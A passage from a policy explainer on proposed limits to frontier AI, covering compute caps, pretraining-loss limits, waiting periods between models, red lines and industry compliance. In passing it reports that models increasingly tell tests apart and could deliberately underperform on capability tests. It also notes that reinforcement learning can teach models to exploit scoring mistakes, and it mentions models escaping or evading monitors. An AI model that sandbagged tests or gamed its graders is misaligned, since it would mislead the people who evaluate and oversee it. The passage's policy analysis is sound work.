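The four-month notice period is roughly the shortest time in which a leading data centre has been built. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members could leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues want 12 months because they see a departure as a danger to everyone else. A short notice period makes countries more willing to join, but it gives the other members less time to persuade a departing country to stay, or to stop it.

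How a limit ends also matters, because unused means of progress build up under it. Researchers call this an overhang. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP ended suddenly, companies that still had the chips could start training runs of 10^26 FLOP. By the formula from Ho and colleagues, the extra compute alone would give the best new models as much additional capability as the frontier recently gained in 17 months. The gain would be larger if companies had kept buying chips during the cap. Finke would raise the limit in steps. If each step were tenfold, it would add only half as much capability, and researchers could study the new models before the next step.

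### Which losses of control can governments reverse?

Governments that do not want limits today may want them later. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make this harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Possible | Countries refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules; AI companies gain political influence; owners learn to deceive chip monitoring |
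| Difficult | Chips spread out of sight; more companies learn to make them; distributed training improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics becomes less favourable |
| Almost impossible | Algorithms improve; new approaches need far less compute; somebody trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model; a model that can survive on its own escapes |

This ranking is a judgement, and some entries are debatable. For example, companies that have become very powerful may be hard to push back. But most of the political obstacles are in the first two rows, while everything in the last row concerns knowledge or software that people can copy.

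Governments also might not notice when they had waited too long. Barnett points out that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first one too dangerous to exist. This is a reason to take the less disruptive steps early, such as recording where chips are, keeping chip factories concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor data centres. These steps would not slow AI development much, and governments could drop them if the danger turned out to be small.

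Barnett suggests that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing from large cloud companies instead. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to watch, but universities and small firms would depend more on the cloud companies, several of which compete with them in developing AI.

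## What limits on capability have been proposed, and would they be kept?

A limit on capability restricts what a finished model can do, rather than how much computing goes into it. For example, governments could forbid companies to build a model that can hack into power stations, however little computing its training took. Governments would not have to lower such a limit every year as algorithms improved, and companies could still build large models that are harmless.

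Limits on capability are difficult to enforce because somebody has to measure the capability, and most tests need a finished model. Once a model exists, its developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy.

Measuring capability is also getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tracks the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, at which a model fails half the time. On largely software tasks, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. To keep up, evaluators have to write tasks that take an expert several days.

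Models may also notice that someone is testing them. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognises a capability test could deliberately fail it and get a score that is too low, though the study doesn't show that models do this.

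### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks based on capability thresholds. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, a developer names in advance the abilities that would create an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. To test for this ability, the developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often they succeed.

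A developer may go past a threshold of this kind after adding safeguards. The developer also sets the threshold and decides which safeguards are enough.

Anthropic stated in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, meaning the use of AI to speed up the development of better AI. Outsiders can check very little of the evidence about such a claim. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) early in November. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

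METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. But it adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to put it together. Interpreting such evidence takes far more judgement than counting chips.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. Amodei said that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training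 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic gave something up by taking these steps, but it chose them itself and could have chosen others. Its research also continued during the delay, so the model it trains in January may benefit from six more weeks of improved methods.

### A common limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that several companies could share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should therefore compare how well their models predict. The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity:

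loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.69 means a probability of 50%.

A limit on loss has two advantages over a limit on compute. It still applies when better algorithms let a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute. Developers can also forecast loss from small experiments and measure it during pretraining, which hardly any other test of capability allows, so they can stop before they cross the limit.

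Pachocki proposes limits based on loss "and other measurements" (the paragraph is quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. They would then set the next limit in the same way. Pachocki forecasts new "transformative capabilities" once models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and gives no number for the limit itself.

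Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki expects today's main methods of checking alignment to become less reliable as models improve, so new capabilities would have to wait for better oversight. A milestone like this ties the limit to the danger more closely than a fixed date would. But nobody has yet said how good a new monitor must be, or who would decide whether it was good enough.

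### How close is the window?

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

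OpenAI's models from 2024 and early 2025 had losses of roughly 0.88 to 0.90. If the loss was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the trend changed, it would reach 0.70 between about February and June 2027 at the new rate. At the old rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken seven to nine years. An internal OpenAI model that Cotra and Denain left out of their fit is already ahead of the company's public ones.

The acceleration may be smaller than it looks. The new trend covers less than a year, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out.

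The same data show a weakness in the measure. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from what it did after pretraining.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing his own company's loss curve and explaining why he would not base a limit on loss alone. He used OpenAI's losses together with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

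| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text equally well, but OpenAI gave o1 and o3 much more reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as each other and scored 130, 133 and 140.

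Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A model with a low loss is probably strong, but a model with a high loss may be strong too, so loss doesn't provide the upper bound that a safety limit needs.

Kaplan also warns that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce a model that acts against its developers' intentions. A model trained this way can learn to exploit mistakes in how a task is scored. Anthropic uses thousands of such training tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网.

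Losses from different companies are also on different scales, because each company measures loss on its own data and divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,333 tokens and the other's divides it into 1,600, the models' losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, and the second model seems much closer to the limit.

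Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a careless comparison would count against Anthropic, as Davidmanheim notes. This seems easy to fix by having an independent body test every model on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. OpenAI employees replied to this criticism that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule and that an adjustment would not be hard.

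Kaplan would track loss but add three measures: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures would catch a model like o3, but the original difficulty remains, because a company must train a model before it can test what the finished model does.

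Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than it appears from their exchange. Pachocki, whose proposal allows other measurements, acknowledged from the start that loss misses progress made outside pretraining. Neither has suggested a number at which their own company would stop.

### Gaming the measure

A developer could also deliberately raise a model's loss without making the model less useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. If a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, because −ln(0) is infinite. The model could still be extremely capable, and it would pass any limit that required the loss to stay above some level.

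An auditor would easily notice a missing Z. To find subtler tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Sometimes it may not be clear whether a company is cheating. A developer might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to change how it divides text, and either change could affect the loss.

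### What builds up under a limit

A loss limit would also create an overhang, because companies could not train a model past the limit but their researchers could keep finding better methods and save them for later. If methods kept improving at the recent rate during a one-year freeze, the first model trained afterwards could lower the loss by 0.156 at once, a drop that would have taken seven years at the rate before 2026. Someone could also steal the unused methods and use them in a country without a limit.

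Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, a store of resources or capability that could be used later. A company that moves chips away from research can move them back, and a company that delays using a finished model still has a capable model. They propose also restricting research on pretraining methods to reduce the overhang from a loss limit, but such restrictions are hard to enforce.

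They also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for companies to create a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That system could then help build even smarter ones despite the limit. If so, a loss limit adopted now would not slow the development its supporters most want to slow.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. Even a temporary limit gains time, and an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress after the limit is lifted outweighs that gain. Companies might also lift the limit gradually or never lift it. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the worst kinds of gaming, after which companies could improve the rule. They also think companies could add limits on later training to a first agreed standard.

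Others doubt that a weak standard would lead to a better one. In a comment on Davidmanheim's article, Zach Stein-Perlman calls any limit on creating capable models a bad way to slow AI, because algorithms keep improving while the limit is in place. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Without it, companies would have to keep the limit forever or lift it without good reason.

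### Making companies wait before using a new model

A different kind of limit would let companies train a stronger model but delay its use in building the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes this delay as one of five principles for American legislation. The other four are risk assessments, mandatory testing, independent evaluators inside companies, and government power to hold back dangerous models. The delay would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it.

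A wait between generations of AI models gives people time to study each model before it influences the next. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment for models that advance the frontier.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has modelled how much time such measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports these median estimates:

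| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Under the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay affects one training run, while a waiting period slows research each time a better model appears. All these figures are uncertain because they come from simulating a kind of progress that has never happened. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that companies apply it to every small improvement from January 2027 onward.

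The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the company to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, which is very little time to solve problems that researchers have studied for years.

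A waiting period avoids some problems of a loss limit, because it covers abilities gained from reinforcement learning and a company can't escape it by making its pretraining look worse. But somebody still has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable than earlier ones, and a company could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps. The dangerous model would also exist during the wait, so someone could steal it. To check compliance, inspectors would have to see what the company's own researchers use, which is much harder than noticing a product release.

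### Bans on self-replication and superintelligence

Some proposals would forbid particular abilities. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. They agreed on a list of red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The other red lines concerned AI systems seeking power, assisting weapons development, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving their creators.

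The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people and many organisations supported in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Its supporters gave self-replication as one example but left the choice of red lines to governments. In his essay, Amodei welcomes a recent White House step towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help governments respond to a breach, but it doesn't prohibit anything.

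A ban on self-replication looks easier to apply than a general limit on capability, because testers can see whether a model has set up a working copy. But its effect depends on the wording. If the ban covers the ability to replicate, as the Beijing statement suggests, it would already apply to open-weight models that have copied themselves in tests, and nobody can recall those. If it covers only unauthorised copying, developers can keep building models that can replicate, and the ban works only if nobody gives those models the wrong instruction.

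The part about self-improvement is even harder to define. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, with people approving the work at various points. Amodei describes a spectrum, from AI that makes a chip's calculations more efficient to AI that designs its successor alone. A rule requiring human approval would do little to limit self-improvement if a manager could approve a month of automated research with one signature.

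The broadest proposed ban is in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

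These conditions specify who must be convinced but not what evidence should convince them. A government would also need to identify which projects to stop before any of them produced superintelligence. Since it can't test for an ability that no system has yet, it would have to rely on warning signs such as training compute, pretraining loss or the speed of automated research. In practice, governments would therefore enforce a ban on superintelligence through the other kinds of limits.

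### American control over releases

In 2026 the United States began to control which AI models companies may release, without passing a law to do so. In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

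*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats this as licensing in practice. The case shows that a government can take a hosted model off the market very quickly. The same power would be nearly useless against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

Release controls also come too late to stop a company from using a model for its own research, where the model might do most to speed up development of the next one. Amodei therefore wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as public release, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects disputes over almost every use of it, because the science of assessing AI risk is still poor.

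The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. As long as the criteria are secret, a company can't know in advance which abilities would lead officials to block a model, and the public can't tell whether officials treat all companies alike.

### Would companies comply?

Leaders of the main American AI companies say they want to slow down together. Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported Pachocki's common limits. Altman linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which, he said, companies had agreed to establish safety standards.

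Companies would find it harder to keep a limit than to endorse one. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days after every new model while its competitors didn't would probably lose its position, customers and investors. Anthropic went public in November, so it now has shareholders who may object. A common limit would remove much of this disadvantage, but only while each company believed the others were obeying it.

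Employees are one source of pressure in the other direction. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Companies depend on such people and compete to hire them. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, other companies soon become interested in it. But the signatories turned to the government, which suggests that many of them did not expect companies to pace development on their own.

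OpenAI has described a pause in September 2026 and Anthropic a six-week delay, so companies will sometimes slow down without a law requiring it. But these voluntary pauses are weak evidence of how a company would act if obeying a shared limit meant letting a competitor overtake it.

Some critics suspect that the companies want limits for self-interested reasons. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself, for example by making compliance too expensive for new competitors. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn this accusation before.

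The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Mandatory audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a loss limit would stop followers from overtaking the leaders. But a waiting period hurts the company with the strongest model most, since a company with a weaker model has less to gain from using it. Lawmakers could also reduce the burden on newcomers by applying the rules only to models near the frontier. An industry's interest in a rule is a reason to examine the rule's details, but it doesn't by itself show that the danger is imaginary.

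The main proposed safeguard against cheating is to have independent evaluators work inside the companies. Amodei wants the law to give them roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun to work with such evaluators. The evaluators could check training code for signs that a company had manipulated its loss, and internal records for signs that researchers were using a model during its waiting period. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several organisations check its figures on how well people oversee its AI agents.

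An evaluator who finds a violation still needs a way to tell someone who can act on it. As METR found in the October assessment, a company can let outsiders see the evidence and then stop them from publishing most of it. A law could solve this by letting evaluators report everything to a regulator in confidence. Without such a regulator, evaluators can only publish what the company allows and hope that public criticism is enough.

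### Foreign developers

An American limit would bind American companies, but Chinese developers could ignore it. A single 90-day wait is about as long as the best public American models' lead over Chinese open-weight models, although the lead might not shrink by that much. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so slower American progress could slow them too, and export controls limit how much computing power they can buy.

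The United States also has some influence over foreign developers that use American chips or cloud services. It could make a capability limit a condition of access, but it would then need to test the models of companies that have no reason to cooperate. This condition would not affect developers that use Chinese chips, and a ban on selling their models in America would not stop anyone from downloading published weights.

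Amodei wants to combine slower development at home with export controls and talks with China. He rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

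They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. If researchers could learn to control much more capable AI within a year or so, the American lead and a few delays might be nearly enough. Lifland expects the work to take many years, and in that case a limit on American companies alone could not last long enough.
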